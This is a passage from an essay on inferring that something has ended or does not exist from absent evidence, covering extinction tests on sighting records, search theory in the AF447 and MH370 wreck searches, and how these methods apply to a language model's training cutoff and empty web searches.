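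The answer also depends on the prior. Someone who initially gave the species a 90% chance of surviving the whole period should still give it a 68% chance after seeing the record. The timing of the prior also matters. In Solow's formula, the even odds describe belief before the first sighting. Someone who instead considers extinction and survival equally likely after the sighting in year 40, with extinction equally likely in each of the next 20 years, should give the species a 7% chance of survival.

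### Where the record starts and what counts as a sighting

Time in these formulas runs from the start of the observation period. If researchers use the first sighting as the start, they have to remove it from the count, as McCrea and colleagues explain, because its date is no longer free to vary. Smith and Solow follow this convention for the Caribbean monk seal, which has only five modern sightings, in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Starting in 1915 leaves four sightings, the last of them 37 years into a 96-year record ending in 2011. The p-value is (37/96)⁴, or 0.022. Counting the 1915 sighting as well would have given 0.0085, which would have overstated the evidence for extinction. The Bayes factor for the same four sightings is 0.18, so with even prior odds the probability that the seal survives is 15%.

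Researchers can keep the first sighting if they know the start date from another source. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, did so for red foxes in Tasmania because they had fairly good independent information about when the foxes arrived.

Sightings also have to be independent. Five reports of the same bird at the same place on the same day should count as one sighting. Treating them as five would inflate n and make the later absence of sightings look more significant than it is.

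### Declining rates and the most recent sightings

A species that is dying out usually becomes rarer first, so sightings thin out before they stop. Solow's second test allows for this by assuming that the sighting rate falls exponentially. *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow, 1993) applies it to the black-footed ferret in Wyoming, which had 28 confirmed sightings, the last in month 153 of a 229-month record. The p-value was 0.050, whereas the constant-rate formula would have given about 1 in 80,000. For the monk seal, allowing for a decline raises the p-value from 0.022 to 0.17. Smith and Solow see no sign of a decline in the seal's record before 1952, although four or five dates could hardly reveal one.

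Solow also simulated how often this test would detect a real extinction. In one set of simulations, the species died out halfway through the record, which contained ten sightings. The test detected 44% of extinctions when the sighting rate had fallen to about 61% of its original level by the time of extinction, and only 14% of them when the rate had fallen to about 14%. With twenty sightings, it detected 85% and 32%. Solow remarks that, paradoxically, extinction is easier to detect in a common species than in a rare one.

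Another method, optimal linear estimation, does not assume any particular pattern of decline. It uses only the most recent sightings, usually five to ten, so it needs neither the start of the record nor the total number of sightings. The last few dates in a long record approximately follow the Weibull extreme value distribution, whatever the shape of the whole record, and the method estimates the extinction date as a weighted sum of those dates. *When Did Carcharocles megalodon Become Extinct?*, which applied the method to fossils of a giant shark, explains that the method in effect uses the spacing between sightings to infer when no more will occur.

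The approximation is less accurate for shorter records. Smith and Solow illustrate a related test by treating the monk seal's five sightings as the latest of many, which gives a p-value of 0.072, but they note that this assumption is not justified. Analyses of the same sighting dates have thus produced p-values of 0.022, 0.072 and 0.17 for the seal.

### Uncertain sightings and the ivory-billed woodpecker

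All these methods assume that the last sighting was real, but for famous missing animals it is often the most doubtful one. Counting a blurred photograph taken decades after the last specimen can shorten the time since the last sighting by decades, and the photograph should be excluded if it shows another species.

The ivory-billed woodpecker is the best-studied example. The last widely accepted sighting of this very large bird in North America was in 1944. In 2005 *Science* published a report of its rediscovery, based on a 2004 video in which a bird appears for four seconds. The images were blurred and pixelated, and other ornithologists soon argued that they showed a pileated woodpecker, a similar living species. Conservation money had already gone into recovery plans, and extensive searches found no conclusive evidence.

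Solow, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-Billed Woodpecker*, analysed a compilation of 68 sightings of the bird that begins in 1897. They classed 39 as certain and 29 as uncertain, and assumed that valid and invalid sightings arise independently at constant rates. In their version of the record, every uncertain sighting came after the last certain one. Solow and Beet (2014), in *On uncertain sightings and inference about extinction*, reanalysed the same sightings. They considered this separation in time an artefact and allowed certain and uncertain sightings to overlap. They then compared a model in which certain sightings and valid uncertain ones come from a single process with a model in which they come from separate processes.

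*Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* (Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues, 2020) estimated the date of extinction instead. It counted a sighting as certain only if it had left physical evidence, such as a specimen or an undisputed photograph, and the last such sighting was in 1939. *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* (2016) used Solow's constant-rate test but gave every sighting a reliability score. Physical evidence scored between 0.8 and 0.9, records that experts accepted between 0.6 and 0.8, and controversial ones between 0.1 and 0.4.

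| Analysis | Treatment of uncertain sightings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solow and colleagues | Valid and invalid sightings arise independently | Bayes factor of 4.03 for extinction |
| Solow and Beet, first model | Valid ones share a process with certain sightings | Does not favour extinction |
| Solow and Beet, second model | Valid ones have a separate process | Favours extinction |
| Kodikara and colleagues | Left out | Extinct about 1940, at latest about 1944 |
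| Kodikara and colleagues | Included as uncertain | Extinct about 1940, at latest about 1945 |
| Kodikara and colleagues | Counted as certain | Median extinction year 2080, so probably alive |
| *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* | Highest reliability scores | p = 0.065 |
| *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* | Middle reliability scores | p = 0.019 |
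| *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* | Lowest reliability scores | p = 0.0005 |

The models' results differ mostly because of which sighting each treats as the last. Kodikara and colleagues report that Solow and Beet's first model is sensitive to the last uncertain sighting and their second to the last certain one. In the first model, a doubtful glimpse in 2004 can come from the same process as the museum specimens, so that process may never have stopped. The second gives certain sightings their own rate, which makes decades without one strong evidence against survival, however many glimpses people report.

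Similarly, lowering the reliability scores of all sightings strengthens the case for extinction, because the latest sightings are the most controversial and lose most of their weight. The estimated extinction year is 2005 with the highest scores and 1987 with the lowest.

Kodikara and colleagues tested the effect of uncertain sightings with three invented 100-year records, each with certain sightings only in the first 24 years. Adding a low, steady rate of uncertain sightings barely changed the estimated extinction date. When they added many, which continued for decades after the last certain sighting and then dropped off, the estimate moved to about the time of the drop. The rate of reports should fall at extinction, because every later report is a mistake, whereas misidentification alone would produce a steady rate.

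However, their date of about 1940 for the woodpecker's extinction is much firmer than the evidence warrants. They estimated that a living population would yield physical evidence in about half of all years. At that rate, there would be only a 3% chance of five years without any, so the estimated extinction date has to fall soon after 1939. But the rate depends on how many birds there are and on what people do when they see one. A remnant population would leave far fewer specimens, especially once collectors stopped shooting the birds. The Bayes factor of 4.03 gives a more cautious result: starting from even odds, the woodpecker has a 20% chance of survival.

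Searches have not settled whether the ivory-billed woodpecker is extinct. *Multiple lines of evidence suggest the persistence of the Ivory‐billed Woodpecker* (2023) describes ten years of work at a site in Louisiana, with about 70,000 hours of sound recordings, 472,550 hours of trail-camera operation and 3,265 drone flights. It reports repeated visits by several birds and calls the US Fish and Wildlife Service's 2021 proposal to declare the species extinct premature. Ornithologists have not generally accepted any report since 1944. In *Comments on "Echo of extinction"*, Michael Collins (2025) argues that the bird survives and points to the whooping crane, which recovered from about 20 birds in the 1930s. The crane shows that a tiny population can last for decades, which is a reason to expect few sightings, but it is not evidence that any particular woodpecker was an ivory-bill.

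Choosing the model that best fits the record will not resolve this, since McCrea and colleagues hold that sighting data alone cannot test the models' assumptions. They advise researchers to choose one method based on how people made and recorded the sightings, and generally not to run several on the same case.

### How the estimates fare when the truth is known

In a laboratory, researchers can watch a population die out and compare the true extinction date with an estimate made from a partial sighting record. Worsfold, Clements and colleagues (2013) did this for optimal linear estimation, using small experimental communities, in *Experimentally testing the accuracy of an extinction estimator*. The estimates were generally accurate and precise, but some were too early and others too late. Accuracy varied with the species and with changes in the simulated observers' search effort.

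Solow's Bayes factor did less well in a similar test. In *An experimental test of a Bayesian method for inferring extinction*, Clements, Lee and McCarthy (2014) used five laboratory populations of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled organism, that had died out. They generated sightings by sampling from the recorded population sizes. The method generally overestimated the probability of survival, and was most accurate when the prior probability of survival was only 0.1. But when the simulated observers searched little of the habitat, it inferred extinction too early. A rival method that includes search effort generally did better.

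These are populations of microbes with a complete count at every step, so the size of the errors may differ for birds. *Examining the Extinction of the Barbary Lion* (2013) cites a comparison of models on presumed extinct North American birds, in which the constant-rate model fitted the records as well as more complex ones or better. But fit to past sightings is a weaker test of a model than checking its estimate against a known extinction date.

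The great auk, a flightless seabird, comes closer to a known case of extinction in the wild. According to the usual account, hunters killed the last confirmed pair in Iceland in 1844.

Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues (2026), in *When dates disagree*, collected 143 historical sightings and applied the second of Solow and Beet's models. The model gave an extinction date of 1848 from specimens and confirmed sightings, and 1860, with a range of 1846 to 1867, from confirmed and unconfirmed sightings together. A different method, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, gave 2037. The sighting model was accurate to within a couple of decades, and the choice of evidence mattered more than any refinement of the formula.

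### Declarations and rediscoveries

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) lists a species as extinct on its Red List of threatened species only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". It also expects suitable surveys of the species' range. The slender-billed curlew is a migratory wading bird whose last undisputed sighting was in Morocco in February 1995. The IUCN declared it extinct thirty years later, in October 2025. McCrea and colleagues recommend treating a sighting-record calculation as only one line of evidence.

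The caution is understandable, since Snyderman and colleagues report that scientists have wrongly classed more than 100 vertebrate species as extinct. That figure counts only known errors. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of extinction declarations and enough time for mistakes to surface.

A species can survive undetected even after a thorough search. Kodikara and colleagues recount the case of the Aldabra banded snail, from an atoll in the Seychelles, which a biologist declared extinct in 2007. Nobody had found one since 1997, despite targeted surveys in 2005 and 2006, but it was rediscovered in 2014. Statistical analysis can at least show that extinction is uncertain. In *Taxonomy and conservation of grassland earless dragons*, Melville, Chaplin and colleagues (2019) applied five estimators to the sighting record of an Australian lizard last confidently seen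 in 1969, and could not tell whether it was extinct. They urged further surveys, and in 2023 surveyors found it alive near Melbourne.

Wrongly declaring a species extinct can also cause its extinction, because people may stop protecting the survivors. Conservationists call this Romeo's error. Allowing for doubtful sightings makes the error less likely but leaves more cases undecided. In *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds*, doing so raised the number of birds whose estimated extinction date might fall after 2008 from 6 to 14.

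### Applying the method to a language model

Solow's test is used to judge whether something that certainly existed has ended. The same question arises when a user asks a model whether a software project is dead, a magazine has closed or a company has dropped a product line. Here, a sighting is dated evidence of activity, such as a new software release or magazine issue. Pages that only mention the project don't count, because people keep writing about dead projects. Fifty news sites that copy one press release count as a single sighting.

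The observation period has to end at the model's cutoff. Suppose a software library first appeared in January 2020 and had ten further releases, the last in May 2023. The model's knowledge ends in January 2025, and a user asks in September 2026 whether the library is dead. Measured in months, the values are the same as in the earlier example, with n = 10, t = 40 and T = 60. Starting from even odds, there is a 19% chance that the library was still alive in January 2025.

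If the model counts up to today's date instead, T becomes 80. The p-value falls from 0.017 to 0.001, and the probability of survival from 19% to less than 2%. The extra confidence is unjustified, because the model could not have seen any release from the added 20 months.

Using the last date in the training data as the endpoint can cause a smaller error of the same kind, because coverage thins out toward the end. If the last five months contained almost nothing about such libraries, T should be 55, and the probability of survival rises to 35%. The reliable knowledge date is therefore a better endpoint. A model may also forget recent releases more easily than older ones that many pages discuss, which would look like a declining sighting rate.

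Even a sound calculation describes the library only at the cutoff. The project may have been revived or abandoned since. The model can report that it has no record of a release after May 2023 and that the project seemed inactive by January 2025. If the user mentions a release from last month, that is an uncertain sighting from after the record ends, and the earlier lack of releases doesn't contradict it. One verified release would prove that the project is still active, just as one certain sighting proves that a species survives.

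The method cannot show that something never existed, because without any sightings there is no last sighting time t and no earlier sighting rate to compare with the later absence of sightings. A single sighting is enough for a weak inference. IMERSS's *Solow calculation (Prior I)* then gives a Bayes factor of 1 / ln(T/t), where T is the length of the record. One sighting in year 40 of 60 gives a factor of 2.5 in favour of survival, mainly because the sighting rules out every earlier extinction date.

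For a name that it has never met, a model has to borrow a rate from similar things. If things of that kind produce r mentions a month that the model would recall, and this one appeared L months before the end of the record, the chance of complete silence is e^(−rL). The detection probability is then:

d = 1 − e^(−rL)

A phone that gets two such mentions a month would have a d of 0.998 after three months. A village festival that gets one every hundred months would have a d of only 0.45 after five years.

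The borrowed rate should not be a simple average. Suppose that half the things in a group are like the phone and half are like the festival, and that all of them appeared five years before the end of the record. Their average rate is about one mention a month, which would make 60 months without a mention practically impossible. But the things like the festival would each have a 55% chance of going unmentioned for that long, so the true chance across the whole group is 27%. If an unfamiliar name initially had a 50% chance of being real, it would still have about a 22% chance after 60 months without a mention. Using the average rate would put that chance at almost zero.

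## Search effort and the weight of an empty search

The weight of an absence depends on how much searching went into it. Solow's test counts the years since the last sighting, but a year without a sighting is much better evidence if fifty people combed the swamp than if nobody visited it. The mathematics of search dates from the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines, as *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) recounts. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, later published the theory in a series of papers. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) deals with the uncertainty of detection, since a searcher can pass close to a target and still miss it.

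### The random-search formula

Suppose a ship is looking for a wreck somewhere in an area A. Its sonar covers a strip of width W, and the ship sails a total distance L. The search effort relative to the area is then

z = W × L / A

Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute that applied this theory to hunting, uses an effective width for W. This width is the area under a curve that shows how the chance of detection falls with distance from the searcher's path. A sensor that detects everything within 50 metres on either side can have the same effective width, 100 metres, as one that detects only some things but does so from much further away.

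If z is 1, the ship has swept an area equal to A. With perfect sonar and neatly parallel strips, it would be certain to find the wreck. A ship on a random course would cross some places twice and miss others, and its chance of success follows in four steps:

1. Divide the course into k short pieces, each of which covers a share z/k of the area.
2. The chance that one piece misses the wreck is 1 − z/k.
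3. If the pieces fall independently of each other, the chance that they all miss is (1 − z/k)ᵏ, which approaches e^(−z) as the pieces get shorter.
4. The detection probability is therefore:

d = 1 − e^(−z)

| Effort z | Detection probability d | Chance of missing a wreck that is there | Chance that the wreck is there after an empty search, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 27% |
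| 2 | 86% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Each further unit of effort finds 63% of the wrecks that the earlier effort would have missed, so the first unit finds far more wrecks than the third. The formula for a name absent from a model's training data, d = 1 − e^(−rL), is the same, with the expected number of mentions, rL, in place of z.

### How a failed search moves probability

An empty search lowers the probability that a thing is in the place searched and raises the probability of every other possibility, including that it does not exist. Suppose a thing has a 50% chance of being in region A, a 30% chance of being in region B, and a 20% chance of not existing. Someone searches A with an effort of 2 and finds nothing.

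| Possibility | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| In region A | 50% | 12% |
| In region B | 30% | 53% |
| Does not exist | 20% | 35% |

The thorough search of A lowered the probability that the thing exists only from 80% to 65%. It also made the thing more likely to be in B, although nobody has looked there. For a language model, the period after its training cutoff is an unsearched region like B.

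These percentages are only as accurate as the searcher's first guess about where the target might be. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* distinguishes the true chance of success from the chance a searcher calculates using such a guess. It proves that, for a target that does not move, the true chance approaches 1 as search time grows without limit, provided the search follows a uniformly optimal plan, meaning one that is the best possible at every moment. Real searches end much sooner, and more time does not help if the instrument cannot detect the target.

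### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, worked out that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit an acoustic signal in water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches of other parts of the seabed in August 2009 and in April and May 2010 also failed to find the wreck.

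The BEA then asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be, given the evidence so far. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts first drew 75,000 possible positions from a mixture of three distributions. One spread the probability evenly over the circle, one came from nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude, and one came from tracing the drift of recovered bodies backward. They then reduced the weight of each position according to how likely the failed searches were to have found a wreck there.

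For the beacon search, Stone and colleagues estimated that the ships' sensors had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They capped the estimate there because figures based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic. Records of earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were so close together that either both survived or both failed, it was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which made the detection probability 0.77. They therefore multiplied the weight of every position the ships had passed by 0.23.

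They were even more cautious about the first search, in which aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. They calculated that so long a failure was unlikely, so they assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Under this assumption, the failure could reduce the weight of a position by at most 30%, however thorough the search seemed.

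Stone and colleagues still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming both had failed. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after about a week. The wreck lay in an area that had a high probability on the second map and that the beacon search had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon produced no signal when the BEA connected it to a fully charged battery.

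In hindsight, Stone and colleagues think they should have calculated the wreck's location and the state of the beacons together. In a simplified version, the beacons share the same fate, with a 20% chance of being dead, and the wreck is as likely as not to be in the area the ships covered. Hearing nothing raises the chance that the beacons are dead from 20% to 31%, or to 71% if the wreck is in the covered area. Sending the ships back would have added little, because dead beacons are silent on every pass and the ships would still have had a 20% chance of missing a wreck directly below them.

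In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, the statistician A. H. Welsh (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because someone had already searched it. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) confirms that the beacon search passed over the wreck and would very probably have found it if the beacons had worked.

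Stone and colleagues also claim that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They are judging their own method by a single success, and Welsh asks whether a Bayesian analysis of the same drift data would have chosen a different area. The case better supports the narrower point that a searcher should always assign some probability to the instrument being faulty.

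### MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Satellite signals suggested that it came down in the southern Indian Ocean, near a long curve that investigators call the seventh arc. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search until January 2017.

The ATSB wanted to be able to rule out any seabed it had searched. It required sonar that could detect an object about the size of an engine, and every sonar system first had to find five targets that the searchers had placed on the seabed. ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) describes a search of more than 120,000 square kilometres, in which analysts marked 661 objects or features of interest. The searchers examined the 82 most promising and found four shipwrecks but no aircraft. The report also gives each kind of sonar data its own detection probability:

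| Sonar data | Chance of detecting the debris field |
|---|---|
| Good quality | More than 95% |
| Difficult seabed, such as rock fields | 50–90%, usually taken as 70% |
| Gaps in the data | 0% |

The search therefore made it very unlikely that the wreck lay on the well-imaged seabed, but it provided no evidence about the gaps. The searchers covered 48% of the difficult areas at least twice. If each pass had a 70% chance of detecting the debris, two independent passes would detect it 91% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a rock that hides debris from the first pass may also hide it from the second.

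The empty search also changed what investigators believed about the flight. According to ATSB's *MH370* (2016), the record of an expert review, the satellite data had at first favoured two autopilot settings that would have taken the aircraft to the southern part of the search area. When searchers found nothing there, settings that led further north became more likely. Ocean drift studies also pointed north, partly because nobody had found debris on the Australian coast. The experts recommended searching another 25,000 square kilometres and concluded that this would exhaust all prospective areas.

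Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched immediately north of the first area in 2018. Gartland (2026), in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6*, reports that the company covered more than 112,000 square kilometres, over four times what the experts had recommended, and again did not find the aircraft. ATSB's *MH370 search overview* gives a combined area of close to 200,000 square kilometres for the two searches, so the separate figures probably include some overlap.

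If searchers find nothing in any of the likely places, the list of likely places may be wrong. Suppose investigators were 90% sure that the wreck was in an area and then searched it with a 95% chance of detection. If they find nothing, there is a 69% chance that the wreck is somewhere else and a 31% chance that they missed it. Gartland lists several crash sites proposed by independent investigators, pilots and an oceanographer, and searchers have already covered the main part of one of them twice.

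The company searched again briefly in March 2025, and once more from the end of that year until January 2026. The last search found nothing (AFP, *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery*, 2026). In June, Malaysia extended the contract to 30 June 2027 so that the company could finish the remaining 7,428.54 square kilometres (Associated Press, *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive*, 2026). The search resumed on 6 December 2026 and will take 60 days in total, with breaks for bad weather. Schuler (2026), in *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*, gives the target area as 15,000 square kilometres, which may include seabed that the company has already covered. Ocean Infinity will receive $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise.

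Nobody has taken the empty seabed as evidence that the wreck does not exist. An aircraft certainly disappeared, and pieces of it have washed ashore, so the base rate p is 1, and the basic rule gives a probability of existence of 1 whatever the value of d. For a user who is holding an iPhone Duo, p is also 1, so a model's failure to recall the phone should not make them doubt that it exists.

### Repeated visits and the rule of three

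Ecologists often search in separate visits. Let v be the chance of seeing a species on one visit to a site where it lives. The chance of missing it on every one of n independent visits is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of visits needed for 95% confidence that the species is absent:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v)

The ecologist Marc Kéry applied this rule to surveys of snakes, which are hard to see. If v is 0.3, the formula gives 8.4, so a surveyor needs nine visits. The number falls to five if v is 0.5 and rises to 29 if v is 0.1.

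The 95% is the probability of detecting the snakes if they are present, not the probability that they are absent. Nine visits with a v of 0.3 give a d of 0.96. A site that had a 50% chance of having snakes beforehand still has a 4% chance after nine empty visits. Excellent habitat with a 90% chance beforehand still has a 27% chance. The visits also have to be independent. Nine visits in one cold week, when the snakes stay underground, provide little more evidence than one.

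A related rule limits how common something could be when a sample contains none of it. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, the same 3 as in the last row of the effort table. After n checks without a find, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

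If a tester checks 100 randomly chosen denials from a model and all of them are correct, the model's rate of false denials could still be as high as about 3%. Similarly, if a researcher reads 300 random documents from a training collection and none mentions a certain festival, up to 1% of the documents might still mention it, which would be ten million documents in a collection of a billion. Sampling is therefore not a practical way to show that a rare name is missing from the data, and the researcher would have to search the whole collection.

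### Extinction tests that include effort

In 1998, Michael McCarthy adapted Solow's test to changes in search effort by replacing the two times in (t/T)ⁿ with amounts of effort. The p-value is then

p = (effort up to the last sighting / total effort)ⁿ

The earlier example had ten sightings in 60 years, the last in year 40, and a p-value of 0.017. With the same sighting dates, the p-value rises to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, if people did 90% of their searching in the first 40 years, and the record then gives hardly any reason to think the species is extinct. If they did only half of their searching in those years, the p-value falls to 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001.

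In their laboratory test, Clements and colleagues compared Solow's method with a later one that Thompson and colleagues published in 2013. The later method records each period as a survey that found the species, a survey that did not, or no survey at all. Solow's method cannot record a period without a survey, and it amounts to a special case in which search effort is constant and perfect.

The researchers varied the share of the habitat that their simulated observers searched from 5% to 95%. In some runs it stayed constant, and in others it rose, fell or changed at random. Including effort gave more reasonable estimates overall, but it also introduced errors. When observers searched much of the habitat, the method of Thompson and colleagues often classed a population as extinct before it had died out, especially if individuals were hard to see. When they searched little of it, the method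 tended to indicate survival after the population was gone. Its estimates were also often too optimistic when effort declined over time and the organisms were easy to see.

The prior mattered more for this method than for Solow's, and a prior of 0.5 worked best. Clements and colleagues recommend the method wherever people have recorded search effort. Two of the three, Lee and McCarthy, helped devise it, so an independent test would be useful, though the comparison is more credible because they report their own method's errors.

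### Documents and web queries as effort

A language model's equivalent of search effort is the amount of relevant text in its training data. Suppose one in 10,000 pages about local trades mentions a typical plumber. If the training data contains 5,000 such pages, z is 0.5 and the plumber has a 39% chance of appearing in it. With 30,000 pages, z is 3 and the chance is 95%. These percentages are only the coverage, which must be multiplied by recall to get d.

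The calculation assumes that the pages are independent. If the 30,000 pages are six copies each of the same 5,000, z is still 0.5. Near-copies add almost as little, since a hundred directories compiled from one commercial database will all omit any plumber the database omits. The calculation should count the separate chances people had to write about the thing.

A model that can search the web can search further after the user asks a question. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a search engine has indexed a page about a real product, and an 80% chance that a query finds the page if it is indexed. One query then finds the product 56% of the time. If five differently worded queries were independent, all five would fail together less than 2% of the time. But they all use the same index, so rewording the query cannot help when the page is missing.

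| Searches, all empty | Chance of missing a real product | Chance that the product exists, if it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 44% | 80% |
| Five queries, wrongly treated as independent | 1.6% | 13% |
| Five queries to one index | 30% | 73% |
| Five queries to each of two independent indexes | 9% | 45% |

After five empty queries, a model that treats them as independent would deny that the product exists, although there is still a 73% chance that it does. Trying a sixth wording would barely change that probability. Using a second search engine or checking the manufacturer's website would be more informative, because either can find a product that is missing from the first index.

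Web search and training data may also share gaps. A report behind a paywall can be missing from both, so if the model has no knowledge of the report, an empty web search adds little evidence that it doesn't exist. A web search adds the most evidence about things that appeared after the training cutoff, because that is where the two sources differ most.

A search tool can also fail completely. It may lose its connection, send a malformed query or discard the results. If it then returns an empty list without an error message, the model cannot distinguish the fault from a true absence. Suppose a tool has a 5% chance of being broken and finds 95% of real products when it works. If a product had a 90% chance of existing before the search and the tool returns nothing, there is now a 47% chance that the product exists and a 27% chance that the tool is broken. Repeating the query through the same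 tool would not help if the fault persists.

The ATSB solved this problem by testing its sonar on objects whose positions it knew. A model can do the same by searching for something that certainly exists. If that search also comes back empty, the model should disregard the first result. If it succeeds, the tool is working, and the chance that the product exists falls from 47% to 31%. The test query should be about something as recent and obscure as the product, because a tool that finds the Eiffel Tower may still have an index that ends a month before a new phone's launch.

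## Measurements of what training data covers and how recent it is

Researchers can find a model's effective cutoff, the point in time after which it does markedly worse, by testing it with documents or facts whose dates they know. The ATSB tested its sonar in a similar way, on objects whose positions it knew.

### Old pages in new data

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, to find models' effective cutoffs without asking them questions. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the perplexity of each version. The month with the lowest average perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

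Three models trained only on a dataset called the Pile best fitted the versions of Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the copy in the Pile. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted the versions from mid-2019.

Because these models' training data was public, Cheng and colleagues could index nearly four trillion tokens of it to look for the reason. They found that new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, some of them copies on other websites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

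Deduplication, the step that removes repeated text, missed many of these copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions appeared many times while the 2023 version usually appeared once. Successful deduplication can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile included its Wikipedia copy three times by design, and a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff.

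*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, which makes the open OLMo models, quotes Marone as saying that the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those results.

This method finds the version of a text that a model fits best, not the latest date in its training data. A product that first got a Wikipedia article in 2022 was probably in RedPajama's data, but perhaps only once or twice. If so, coverage is 1, but recall may be close to 0.

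*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, which uses verb tense to estimate when a model's training data ends. The method compares the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will" after phrases such as "In 2019 there". The estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, it missed the end of the training data by 10 months on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which was designed to date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, because that knowledge can be centred on 2019 even when the training data runs to 2023.

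### Dated questions

*LLMLagBench* tests knowledge of events directly. Its makers used a language model to generate about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven a week. The questions they kept are about events nobody could have predicted, such as the fatal shooting of an insurance executive outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Each model tested is instructed to write "I don't know" if it can't answer. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score shifts abruptly.

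| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Measured shifts | Refusals after the last shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
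| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

The table, which covers models from 2024 and 2025, shows that a model's own account of its cutoff is a poor guide. Grok 4's was wrong by about a year and gpt-oss-120b's by about two. Google states the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the smaller one's score drops four months earlier. If their training data was similar, a model's effective cutoff depends partly on how much it can learn from a few mentions, and the months with little coverage are the first that a small model fails to learn.

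Refusals can make a model's training data appear to end earlier than it does. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, its score on those questions drops even if its training data extends past that date.

At least eleven models from nine developers show a shift in the same two weeks of February 2023. *LLMLagBench* suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 shifts there because its main training may have used data up to early 2023, with a lighter update later, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase together. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that something changed in the public text all the companies use.

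Li and colleagues tested whether harder questions could explain the decline by giving the same monthly financial questions to four older models whose training had ended long before. Those models stayed close to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. The newer models' accuracy fell by more than the older models' accuracy changed, so harder questions cannot explain the whole decline. Accuracy reached its low level in June 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff was 30 April, and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated cutoff was 16 February. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the measured and stated cutoff months were both March.

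Li and colleagues also asked for the exact quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Sol was correct for 87% of the results published before its decline and 31% of those published after it. Some of the 31% must be good guesses, given the 10% margin.

A single model can have several effective cutoffs. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on questions about market prices, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on the economy and public policy. Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as reliable up to June, two months before the last of these dates. The model may have predicted some economic figures from earlier ones, or learned a few facts in later stages of training. Either way, it is safest to measure the cutoff on the kind of question that users will ask. *HindsightBench*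 (2026), for example, measures the cutoffs of 15 models on the same decision task that it uses to look for the effects of hindsight.

### Why the last months are thin

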